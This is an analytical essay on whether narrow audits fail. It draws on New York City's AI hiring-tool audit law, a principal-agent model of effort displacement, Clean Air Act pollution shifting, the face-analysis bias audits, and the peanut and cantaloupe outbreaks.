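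Of the published ratios for which the range could be calculated, 70% had a lower limit below 0.8. This is a worst case because it assumes that the missing applicants all came from one group, which is unlikely. The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 10 of the 20 would be women, and the range would narrow to between 0.73 and 0.91. The share of ratios with a lower limit below 0.8 then fell to 28%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased, and both include ratios that were already below 0.8 as reported.

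Groves and colleagues heard about the same problem when they interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Vendors often resisted handing over data, and non-disclosure agreements sometimes stopped auditors from getting it. Some clients did not collect information on sex or ethnicity and believed that this made bias impossible. Auditors sometimes guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city prohibits this. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the population is. An auditor told the researchers that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that would produce "stellar results".

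### Claims that a tool is free of bias

Gerchick and colleagues point out that the law did not require employers to prove that their AI tools were free of racial and gender bias, although some news outlets told the public that it did when the law took effect. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.33 could meet every requirement.

Some vendors and auditors made equally broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The audit's public version apparently did not state how many people were in each group or whether any demographic data was missing. Another tool's online dashboard coloured results green, yellow or red. Every result was green, but the auditor had used only test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including some for which most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues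 found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on any point.

These claims are clear examples of what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, made here by the people selling the tools or the audits. They don't show whether job seekers or employers believed the claims. Job seekers may not have seen them, because the audits were so hard to find.

### Why most employers published nothing

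In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The search and a follow-up survey of the employers turned up 18 audit reports (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices telling candidates about a tool (about 3%). The sample was mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for employers such as restaurants or warehouses.

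Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can know whether the 95% of these employers without an audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use a covered tool, may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have an audit that it posted on an obscure page or kept private. The researchers call this situation "null compliance," meaning that the absence of a report does not reveal whether the employer has complied.

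The uncertainty comes largely from the definition of a covered tool. Software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can use the same software and only one will need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Employers make this judgement themselves, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

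Several people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the weak definition. Advocacy groups had asked the city to remove the words "substantially assist" because they expected employers to use them to avoid the law. Industry groups wanted the words to stay, and the city kept them.

Some employers also appear to have hidden bad results. Auditors told Wright and colleagues about clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Some auditors believed that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. The researchers also know of one employer that removed a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They could not find out why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

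An employer with a bad result has good reason to keep it private. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, and only if the city notices. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit that costs far more. If employers have reasoned this way, the published audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are, and the true share of audits with a low ratio may be well above 53%.

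The law had some effect on employers' behaviour. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, although it used them elsewhere. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits had made clients think about how they develop and use AI. These are isolated reports. Nobody knows whether the human recruiters who replace a tool are less biased, because employers do not have to audit them.

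### The city found one problem and the state found seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

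The 17 are potential violations that the state did not prove. But the gap is hard to explain by differences of opinion alone, because DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* lists the types of problem the Comptroller's staff found, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. Timko and Schmidt wrote it for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement.

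The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the comparison leaves out employers that should have published an audit and did not. To find those employers, the city relied mainly on complaints. But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of them never reached DCWP. On one call, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

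Job seekers would have trouble complaining in any case, because a rejected applicant may not know that the employer used a tool, let alone how much its score counted.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, review audits more carefully and check that employers renew them each year. It declined to search for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

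The law does not appear to have changed since. In late August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the department's public page on the law, still linked to the same law, rule and FAQ. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but it does not amend Local Law 144 or add to the audit that private employers need.

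### Which failures come from the narrow test?

Some of the law's gaps come from its narrow test rather than its enforcement. If the Council had also required auditors to check age, disability and job performance, and had changed nothing else, an auditor would have had to notice if a tool rejected everyone over fifty-five or gave out random scores. Better enforcement would not have closed these gaps, since an employer could comply fully with the present law and still miss both faults.

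The longer list would not have produced many more published audits. Employers could still have decided that the law did not cover their tools, and the hotline would still have misdirected complaints. A longer audit might have reduced the number published, because it would have cost more and given employers more bad results to hide. The opt-outs and weak enforcement are the most likely explanation for the websites with no posted audits, though nobody knows how many of those employers used a covered tool.

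Even for sex and race, which the Council chose to examine, using the median and random test data can measure bias badly. The city could require the ratio at each employer's real cut-off and ban random test data without adding any properties to the audit. Better data on applicants' race and sex would also help, but they may be hard to get, and applicants might be no more willing to disclose a disability.

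The narrow test may still partly explain the missing reports. The Council chose almost exactly the figure that a lawyer would use to begin a discrimination case, made employers publish it, and gave them no legal protection for doing so. Requiring a less incriminating measure might have produced more reports but made them less useful. Wright and colleagues instead suggest setting a minimum impact ratio and defining covered tools by what the software does, so that employers would have less freedom to exempt themselves.

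None of these studies measured how the tools treated older or disabled applicants before and after July 2023. The audit's rules plainly omit age and disability, but New York's record does not show whether the law led employers and vendors to neglect those applicants more.

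## Do the properties nobody checks get worse?

Properties nobody checks sometimes do get worse. When the US government made factories cut their air pollution, some of them put more pollution into rivers. In the best-documented AI case, face-analysis programs from two companies worked almost equally well for different groups of people on the task that auditors had tested, but much less equally on another task. Nobody knows whether the gap on the second task had grown or shrunk, because researchers measured it only once.

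The standard explanation of how a narrow check could make other things worse comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a school could do better by paying a fixed salary and ignoring the scores, even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

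An audit can change a company's incentives in much the same way that a salary changes an employee's. A vendor whose hiring tool has a good impact ratio may win customers and avoid lawsuits, while nobody rewards the vendor for storing interview recordings securely.

### A model with two properties

Suppose that the vendor puts an amount of effort *a*₁ into the impact ratio, which an auditor checks, and *a*₂ into security, which nobody checks. The effort costs the vendor

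(*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2 + *k*·*a*₁·*a*₂.

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. It is above 0 when work on one raises the cost of the other, as happens if the same few engineers do both. It is below 0 when work on one lowers the cost of the other, as may happen if an engineer puts the applicants' records in order.

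Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would do some good teaching without a bonus. The vendor likewise has some motivation of its own, worth *m* per unit of effort on either property, perhaps because its staff take pride in their work or fear a scandal. The audit adds a reward *b* per unit, but only for *a*₁. The vendor therefore chooses its efforts to maximise

(*m* + *b*)·*a*₁ + *m*·*a*₂ − (*a*₁² + *a*₂²)/2 − *k*·*a*₁·*a*₂.

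It should increase each effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

*a*₁ + *k*·*a*₂ = *m* + *b*

*a*₂ + *k*·*a*₁ = *m*

The equation for security gives *a*₂ = *m* − *k*·*a*₁. Putting this into the equation for the impact ratio and rearranging gives

*a*₁ = *m*/(1 + *k*) + *b*/(1 − *k*²)

*a*₂ = *m*/(1 + *k*) − *k*·*b*/(1 − *k*²).

Without the audit, *b* is 0 and both efforts equal *m*/(1 + *k*). The audit therefore changes the effort on security by −*k*·*b*/(1 − *k*²). Effort falls if the two kinds of work compete and rises if they support each other. With *m* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the results are:

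| | Effort on the impact ratio, before and after the audit | Effort on security, before and after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The efforts compete (*k* = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.33 | 0.67 → 0.33 |
| No connection (*k* = 0) | 1.00 → 1.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| The efforts support each other (*k* = −0.5) | 2.00 → 2.67 | 2.00 → 2.33 |

When the efforts compete, the audit doubles the work on the impact ratio and halves the work on security. Raising the reward from 0.5 to 1 would end the work on security. Much of Holmstrom and Milgrom's article concerns an extreme version in which the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. The worker can then switch freely between tasks, so even a small reward for one draws all the effort away from the other.

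Whether the audit does more harm than good depends on what the two properties are worth. If each unit of work on the impact ratio is worth *v*₁ to society and each unit of work on security is worth *v*₂, the audit changes the total by

*b*·(*v*₁ − *k*·*v*₂)/(1 − *k*²).

This is negative when *v*₁ is less than *k*·*v*₂. With *k* = 0.5, the audit does harm overall only if a unit of security work is worth more than twice as much as a unit of work on the impact ratio. If they are worth the same, society gains 0.67 and loses 0.33. (Counting the vendor's own extra costs would make harm somewhat more likely.)

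The calculation is too optimistic if the unexamined property is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who could pay a builder extra for finishing on time but cannot measure the builder's care. If the job is worthless without any care, and the builder can freely trade care for speed, the best contract has no bonus for speed.

Two features of the model limit how often an audit should cause this kind of damage. First, if the vendor had no motivation of its own (*m* = 0) and the efforts competed, it would do no work on security even before the audit, so there would be nothing to lose. Second, the reward (*b*) has to be large enough to change what the vendor does. New York's hiring law sets no pass mark, and few employers published an audit, so *b* may be close to 0 for many firms. With enforcement that weak, the audit would do little harm to the unexamined properties because it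 would have little effect at all.

The value of *k* is an empirical question about real firms, and it may depend on how a company assigns its staff. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that rewarding the first kind doesn't distract anyone from the second.

### Cleaner air and dirtier water

Pollution control is a good place to look for displacement because large American plants report what they release into the air, into water and onto land, even when a rule limits only one of these, so researchers also have data on the releases the rule doesn't cover. The US Clean Air Act doesn't rely on third-party auditors, unlike the pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. But it focuses regulators on one kind of harm and sets legal limits on it, so its incentives are probably stronger than those of most AI audits.

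Under the Act, if a single monitor in a county records too much of certain pollutants, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can declare that the county has failed the standard. The state must then write a plan to clean up the county's air, which sets emission limits for individual plants. The US also regulates water pollution, but less completely. The Clean Water Act's priority list has 126 chemicals, while the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory, the database of what plants report, covers 689.

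*Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution* (Gibson, 2019) found that plants regulated under the Clean Air Act increased their water emissions by 105%. The working paper of the same title (Gibson, 2016) explains the method in more detail. Gibson noticed that when a county failed the standard for particulates (small particles of dust, soot and similar matter), only plants within about a kilometre of a failing monitor cut their air emissions, presumably because state officials concentrated on them. The study therefore counts only these plants as regulated. It compares each plant's emissions before and after regulation, and uses the other plants to account for changes that affected all plants in the same year.

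In the working paper, the regulated plants' air emissions fell by 38%. Before regulation, the average plant released about six times as much into the air as into water, so comparing the percentage changes can mislead. Suppose a plant released 600 pounds into the air and 100 pounds into a river. A 38% fall would reduce the air emissions to 372 pounds, and a 105% rise would increase the river emissions to 205. Total emissions would fall from 700 pounds to 577, but nearly half of what left the air would have ended up in the river. This is only an illustration, since the two percentages come from partly different sets of plants. Gibson did not estimate whether people's health improved or worsened overall.

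Some of the increase has a simple physical explanation. Plants often clean exhaust gas with a wet scrubber, which sprays water and chemicals into the chimney to catch pollutants and leaves dirty water to dispose of. Gibson cites a newspaper report about a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and dumped the liquid waste in a river. In a case like this, water pollution can increase without anyone neglecting it the way a busy engineer might neglect security, because the equipment that reduces the measured air pollution also produces the unmeasured liquid waste.

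The pattern varied by industry. Water emissions from makers of primary metals, such as steel, rose 219%, although their air emissions fell only 4%. Wood-product plants and electric utilities cut air emissions much more, and their clearest increases were in waste left on land. These estimates come from small numbers of regulated plants, and many of the differences between industries could be due to chance.

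Some of the pollution also moved to other plants. In the published article, regulating an average plant raised air emissions by 11% at unregulated plants owned by the same firm. The working paper estimated 13% and used that figure to calculate the effect for a typical firm. The firm's regulated plants cut their emissions by about 4,770 pounds, but its other plants (21 on average) together added about 2,740 pounds, offsetting 57% of the cut. If nothing else in the calculation changed, the published 11% would make the offset about 49%.

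The unregulated plants were in less polluted counties with about a third as many people on average, so the move may still have reduced total harm. This problem also differs from that of an unexamined property, because the rule did cover air pollution, but only in some places. New York City's hiring law similarly leaves companies free to use unaudited tools elsewhere.

Gibson ran several checks on whether air regulation caused the increase in water pollution. Air emissions did not rise just before regulation began, which suggests that a burst of production did not trigger the regulation. At plants that released nothing into the air, water emissions barely changed when regulation began nearby, as one would expect if the air rules caused the increase.

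Gibson's data are weaker than the study's design. Companies report their own emissions, usually estimated from engineering models rather than measured, and only large plants have to report. A plant that installs a scrubber might also start keeping better records of its waste water, which would look like an increase in water emissions. The result also depends somewhat on which plants count as regulated. When Gibson used distances other than 1.07 kilometres, water emissions still rose, but for some distances the increase was no longer statistically significant.

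### Why an earlier study found no shift

In *Estimating Regulation-Induced Substitution*, Greenstone (2003) tested whether the Clean Air Act led the iron and steel industry to move its pollution from the air into rivers or the ground, and found little evidence that it did. The study covered 1987 to 1997. In counties that failed the standards for lead, particulates or ozone, emissions of these pollutants fell overall, and releases into the air fell by about the same amount as releases elsewhere.

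Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies define a regulated plant. Greenstone compared whole counties. If officials concentrate on the plants near a failing monitor, a county average combines a few plants that changed a lot with many that didn't. If one of ten equal plants doubles its water emissions and the others do nothing, the average rises by only 10%, which is easy to miss in noisy data.

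The earlier method also measured changes from one year to the next. Air emissions at the regulated plants mostly fell soon after regulation began and then stayed low. A plant that cuts emissions for two years and then holds steady for eight will have a small average yearly change, even though it has become much cleaner. When Gibson applied methods like Greenstone's to the newer data, the estimated fall in air emissions shrank from 38% to between 1% and 8%. When Gibson compared whole counties, the effects on water and land were too small to distinguish from zero.

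This makes Greenstone's result weaker evidence that displacement did not happen, but it doesn't fully explain the result. Averaging can hide an increase, but it should not turn one into the decrease Greenstone reported. One possible explanation is that Greenstone's comparison combined water and land. In Gibson's data, metal producers released more into water but 78% less onto their own land, so their combined figure might well have fallen. Another is that the EPA changed its reporting rules during the years Greenstone studied. The change alone raised reported pollution sixfold between 1990 and 1991, and Gibson left those years out.

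Gibson's design is better suited to finding displacement. I would expect further study to confirm some of the effect if the estimate didn't depend on relatively few plants.

### One rule for air and water

In 1998 the EPA introduced the Cluster Rule for pulp and paper mills, its first regulation to limit air and water pollution together. Gray and Shadbegian (2015), in *Multimedia Pollution Regulation and Environmental Performance*, followed about 150 mills from 1991 to 2009. Some mills had to meet the new limits for both air and water, some only those for air, and some neither, so the researchers could compare how emissions changed in each group.

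At mills that had to meet both sets of limits, releases of chloroform, a toxic by-product of bleaching, fell by 99% in air and 96% in water compared with the unaffected mills. Both fell partly because bleaching pulp with elemental chlorine produces chloroform that escapes into the air and the water, and a mill that changes its bleaching process produces less of it. In the model's terms, *k* is below 0 because the same work improves both properties. Gray and Shadbegian also found that mills with unexpectedly high chloroform releases into the air tended to have unexpectedly high releases into water, with a correlation of 0.84.

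Other toxic air pollution at these mills fell by 17% to 30%, depending on the statistical model, though the evidence for this was weaker. The EPA had predicted that particulates would fall by 37%, but Gray and Shadbegian found no significant change. Particulates come partly from the mills' boilers, and a new bleaching process doesn't reduce boiler emissions.

Much of the fall in chloroform happened in the 1990s, before the broader rule took effect, when mills were already under pressure from state regulators and the public. The study also cannot show that combining air and water rules made the difference, because no similar group of mills faced the two separately. The nearest comparison is with the mills that had to meet only the air limits. In one of the two statistical models, their total toxic releases rose relative to those of unaffected mills, while their air releases did not change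 significantly. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but the other model showed no such rise.

The contrast between scrubbers and bleaching suggests asking, for any narrow audit, what the easiest way to improve the number would be. A hiring-tool vendor might raise its impact ratio by correcting errors in its records, which would probably make the tool more accurate as well. Or it might drop a useful test of skill on which women score lower. The audit would show the same improvement either way, but dropping the test would leave employers with a worse tool.

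### Face analysis before and after an audit

The closest AI equivalent to these pollution studies began with Gender Shades, an audit of programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. It started in 2016 as Joy Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the results in 2018 and named IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, which makes Face++, as the companies whose programs they had tested. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. No law required the audit, and the companies did not commission it.

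Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error rates fell too, so the companies had not achieved this by making the programs worse for other people.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's about 23%. These error rates make it more likely that the audit prompted the improvements at the audited companies, but they don't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the same way a year earlier, and they may have been improving too.

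So the examined property got better. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, then looked at tasks that the earlier audits had not covered. In October 2019 they tested programs from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no previous audit had included. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, with 20 people in each of four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. For each task, they calculated the difference in accuracy between the group for which the program did best and the group for which it did worst. These are the gaps in percentage points:

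| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing sex | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Recognising a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

That gap had almost disappeared at Microsoft and Amazon, which auditors had already tested publicly on sex. Each group had 400 photographs, 20 of each celebrity, so Microsoft's gap of 0.25 points amounts to one photograph. The pictures were different from those in Gender Shades, so the result also suggests that the companies had done more than tune their programs to the original test.

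When estimating age, however, the programs still did far worse for darker-skinned women than for the group on which they did best, even though any guess within eight years counted as correct. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that the auditors test.

The age gap is the most striking figure in the table, but it should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers calculated each person's age from their date of birth and the date on the uploaded photo, so a photo uploaded years after it was taken would give the wrong age. The groups also differed in average age, from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men, so some of the gap could reflect how hard particular ages are to guess. On the other three tasks, the gaps at Microsoft and Amazon were under 10 points.

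### Getting worse and failing to improve

*Saving Face* measured each program once. Nobody had run the age test on the same photographs in 2017, so Microsoft's gap of 29 points might have been 20 or 40 before Gender Shades. If it was 40, work on the audited task may have helped with age too. The study shows that the improvement on sex did not carry over fully to age, but not that the programs became worse at judging age or that the companies took engineers away from that work.

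Clarifai's age gap was much smaller than those of the two audited companies, but this doesn't establish whether auditing one property makes the unchecked ones worse. Clarifai's program guessed age correctly only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for Microsoft's, and a program that does badly for everyone has less room for a large gap. The three companies also differed in many ways besides their audit history.

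The distinction matters when a legislature is deciding whether to require a narrow audit. If the unexamined properties stay as they were, the audit has done some good and its main fault is that it is incomplete. If they get worse, the legislature has to weigh the damage against the improvement, as in the model, and might do better to require no audit. A before-and-after comparison can mislead. Suppose security is improving by 10% a year across the industry, but by only 4% at firms that have to pass a bias audit. Security at those firms is improving, but the audit may be slowing that improvement, and only a comparison with similar firms outside the mandate would show this.

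Three companies have since withdrawn or restricted the products covered by these face-analysis tests. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall after the follow-up audit, which made it harder for outsiders to test. Hill (2022) reported in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* that Microsoft had decided to withdraw its tools for guessing age, sex and emotion, acknowledging some of the criticism from activists and academics. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* explains that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. The company closed the features to new customers on 21 June 2022 and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them, with an exception for some accessibility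 tools. A smaller accuracy gap would not have answered that objection, because a program that guesses everyone's age and sex correctly can still help a customer discriminate.

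## Do buyers, regulators and the public stop looking once an audit exists?

Some buyers do stop looking, or at least look less than they could. Before two American food-poisoning outbreaks that together killed 42 people, companies accepted the top audit scores of the suppliers who sold them peanuts and melons. Experiments also suggest that shoppers assume a product has good qualities that its label doesn't cover, and that voters and officials want less regulation when companies promise to regulate themselves. The food cases don't show whether the audits caused the lack of scrutiny, because some of the buyers might have checked nothing even without an audit.

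Large buyers demanded these food audits, which American law did not require, and the supplier usually paid for them. The food lawyer Ronald Doering cites an estimate that private food auditing in the United States grew to ten times the size of the federal government's effort. The cheapest audits cost about $1,000 in 2009, while a plant inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cost $8,000, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' (2009) summary of a *New York Times* investigation.

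### A superior rating for a peanut plant

The Peanut Corporation of America made peanut butter, paste and meal in Blakely, Georgia, and sold them to other food companies. In 2008 and 2009, *Salmonella* in its products made at least 691 people ill and killed nine. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) reports that the recall covered more than 3,900 products from over 350 companies.

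In March 2008, the private auditing firm AIB International gave PCA's Blakely plant 910 points out of 1,000, a "superior" rating, in an audit that PCA paid for. According to Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around*, this was a standard check of manufacturing practices that cost about $1,000, while AIB's most thorough audit cost at least $20,000. A spokeswoman for Kellogg, one of PCA's customers, said in a press report reproduced by the trade website Perishable Pundit that the audits were meant to assess the plant's condition and cleanliness against federal rules. According to the same report, auditors were also supposed to review the supplier's own tests for microbes, so *Salmonella* was not entirely outside the audit's scope.

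AIB's auditor noticed some of the problems. In the report, the auditor asked for improvements where containers of product stood open and recommended cleaning and sealing gaps in the upright support beams in the mixing area. AIB's president, James Munyon, later said in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009) that the auditor had also noted a possible route for cross-contamination, mould and that nobody was leading quality assurance. He added that a second auditing firm had visited in April 2008, raised the same concerns and given the plant 91 out of 100.

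Neither score reflected PCA's own *Salmonella* tests. Several had come back positive, and PCA had retested, got a negative result and shipped the product. An FDA inspection record describes a batch of chopped peanuts and peanut meal made in June 2008, some of which PCA shipped before it had any results. One test of the batch was positive and a repeat was negative. An auditor who visited in March could not have known about that batch, however broad the audit.

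Stupak (2009), in *Stupak statement on industry's role in protecting the nation's food supply*, told a congressional hearing that another food company, Nestlé, had sent its own auditors to the Georgia plant in 2002. They found rodent droppings, live beetles and no plan for dealing with hazards such as *Salmonella*. Nestlé's auditors found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006, and the company rejected PCA as a supplier. Each visit lasted a full day and cost Nestlé about $1,800.

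Stupak, who chaired the subcommittee holding the hearing, attributed the difference to who paid the auditor. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because Nestlé saw the Georgia plant six years before AIB's 2008 audit, and the Texas plant was a different building. PCA did not pay Georgia's state inspectors, yet they also reported only minor or quickly corrected problems in 2008. Visitors might also have missed the dirt because, according to a former manager, staff cleaned the plant thoroughly before AIB's annual visit and it was a mess again within a few weeks.

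### What the peanut buyers did with the score

Kellogg began buying peanut paste from PCA in July 2007, after PCA had passed its audits. Kellogg's chief executive, David Mackay, told Congress that the audit reports the company received had raised no concern about pathogens, according to The Washington Times (2009). But Congressman Henry Waxman pointed out that an earlier third-party audit had found no "critical control points" at the Georgia plant. These are steps at which a manufacturer controls a hazard, for example by roasting nuts hot enough to kill bacteria. That finding would have given any buyer who read it a reason to ask how PCA killed *Salmonella*.

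Powell and colleagues think this kind of lapse is common. They write that buyers often do not read audit reports closely and seem to expect a full verification of the product when the auditor has supplied only a snapshot. Brundage and colleagues warn of the same abstraction error in AI audits. The error is easy to make with a single score, because a buyer can file the score without reading about the mould.

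Kellogg still made some checks beyond the audit. CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that the company used suppliers' certificates of analysis, tested ingredients itself, and assessed which ingredients carried the most risk. After the outbreak, Kellogg also began auditing suppliers of high-risk ingredients itself, which suggests that it could have done so earlier.

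Cost is a poor explanation for not visiting. The recall cost Kellogg at least $65 million. Suppose a visit like Nestlé's, at $1,800, had an even chance of preventing such a recall. It would be worth the money if the chance of the recall was greater than

1,800 / (0.5 × 65,000,000) ≈ 0.000055,

or about 1 in 18,000. Kellogg would have needed extraordinary confidence in its other checks to save money by staying at home. More likely, the company regarded the question as settled, though its executives did not put it that way.

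Heather Isely, co-owner of the grocery chain Vitamin Cottage, told Congress that small businesses lacked the resources to audit their suppliers. Without AIB's audit, a buyer like this would probably have had none, so the audit displaced little scrutiny. It also wouldn't make sense for every customer to inspect every supplier. If all 350 companies in the recall had paid for a visit like Nestlé's, they would have spent $630,000 inspecting the same plants. Mackay instead wanted the FDA to carry out an inspection that everyone could rely on.

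### Melons washed without disinfectant

The auditor's criteria contributed more directly to the high score at Jensen Farms, a family business in Granada, Colorado. In 2011, cantaloupes from the farm infected 147 people in 28 states with *Listeria*, a bacterium especially dangerous to older people, and 33 of them died. The most detailed account is the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012), based on committee staff's interviews with the farmers, the distributor, the auditors and the FDA.

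The farm's large retail customers required a third-party audit. One of them gave the distributor, Frontera Produce, a list of about ten acceptable auditors, and the farm chose Primus Labs from that list. Primus subcontracted the audit to Bio Food Safety. On 25 July 2011, about a week before health officials identified the first victim, Bio Food Safety's auditor, James Dilorio, spent roughly four hours at the packing plant and gave it 96%, again a "superior" rating.

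Dilorio marked the plant down for wooden surfaces on the packing tables, a lack of hot water for washing hands, and doors that staff left open. He also wrote on the front page of the report that the water used to wash the melons contained no antimicrobial solution. The farm had added chlorine the year before. FDA officials later named the untreated water as one of two probable causes of the contamination. The other was newly installed washing equipment, built for potatoes and hard to clean.

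The auditor deducted no points from the farm's score for the missing disinfectant. Jerry Walzel, the president of Bio Food Safety, told committee staff that under Primus's policy auditors deducted points only for breaches of FDA regulations. The FDA had no regulations specific to cantaloupes, only draft guidance from 2009. Walzel said that "guidelines are opinions" and "regulations are law." A new food safety law had passed in January 2011, but the FDA did not propose the rules to implement it until two years later (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2013).

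No food case shows the harm of a narrow audit more clearly than this one. The FDA believed that following the guidance would probably have prevented the outbreak. The auditor noticed and recorded a departure from the guidance, but under the audit criteria it did not affect the score. An auditor with no financial tie to the farm would have had to award the same points for the wash water.

Adding the guidance to the criteria might still have changed little. Primus failed a plant if it scored below 80% or had a single "egregious" fault. Dilorio could have failed the farm on points only by deducting more than 16 for the water. After a smaller deduction, the farm would still have passed, and buyers who looked only for a pass would have kept buying its melons. They could have learned about the water from the front page, even without a deduction.

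The audits had problems besides narrow criteria. Walzel had worked as a consultant for Jensen Farms. The farmers said that after his 2010 audit, he advised them to consider replacing their old cooling equipment. He told the committee he could not remember giving that advice. One FDA official, a former auditor, called such advice an inherent conflict of interest. The widow of a man who died also alleged that Dilorio had missed conditions that broke Primus's own standards. If so, the farm might have failed a competent audit under the existing criteria.

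The buyers' reaction is the strongest evidence of crowding out in either case. Two Frontera executives told committee staff that they could not recall a buyer asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something. One of the executives had visited the farm shortly before the audit, but concentrated on its paperwork, particularly the format of shipment records. Retailers' quality-control staff had visited too, and the farmers said that none of these visits had raised any concerns. Despite these visits, nobody seems to have followed up on what the auditor wrote about the water.

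The executives' recollections suggest that buyers considered the matter settled after a pass, but do not establish how often buyers demanded repairs before audits became common.

### Are these cases typical?

Both cases became famous because people died. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that most commercial food businesses undergo some kind of audit or inspection, so almost any business that causes an outbreak will have had one. A good score before an outbreak therefore proves little about audits in general. According to Food Safety News, an FDA adviser also told reporters there was no reason to think Jensen Farms' many faults were typical of cantaloupe growers.

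To find out whether a good score means safer food, researchers would need the scores of many plants, including those that never caused an outbreak. In 2013, Powell and colleagues knew of no study that had compared audit scores with outbreaks. They cite an analysis of more than 160,000 restaurant inspections in Tennessee, which found no difference in scores between restaurants linked to outbreaks and the rest. Those inspectors worked for the government, which suggests that a check can be uninformative even if the inspected business doesn't pay for it. According to a summary on the blog U.S. Food Policy, the legal scholar Timothy Lytton's 2019 book *Outbreak* concludes that experts cannot tell whether measures to reduce contamination have improved public health.

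According to Primus's records, the company conducted about 15,000 audits a year, and 98.1% resulted in a pass in 2008, 97.5% in 2009 and 98.7% in 2010. A pass that almost everyone gets should not reassure a buyer much. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants have a serious hazard and auditors fail 20 plants. Even if all 20 are hazardous, 30 hazardous plants remain among the 980 that passed. A buyer's chance of choosing a hazardous plant falls from 5% to 3.1%, or by less if some of the failed plants were safe.

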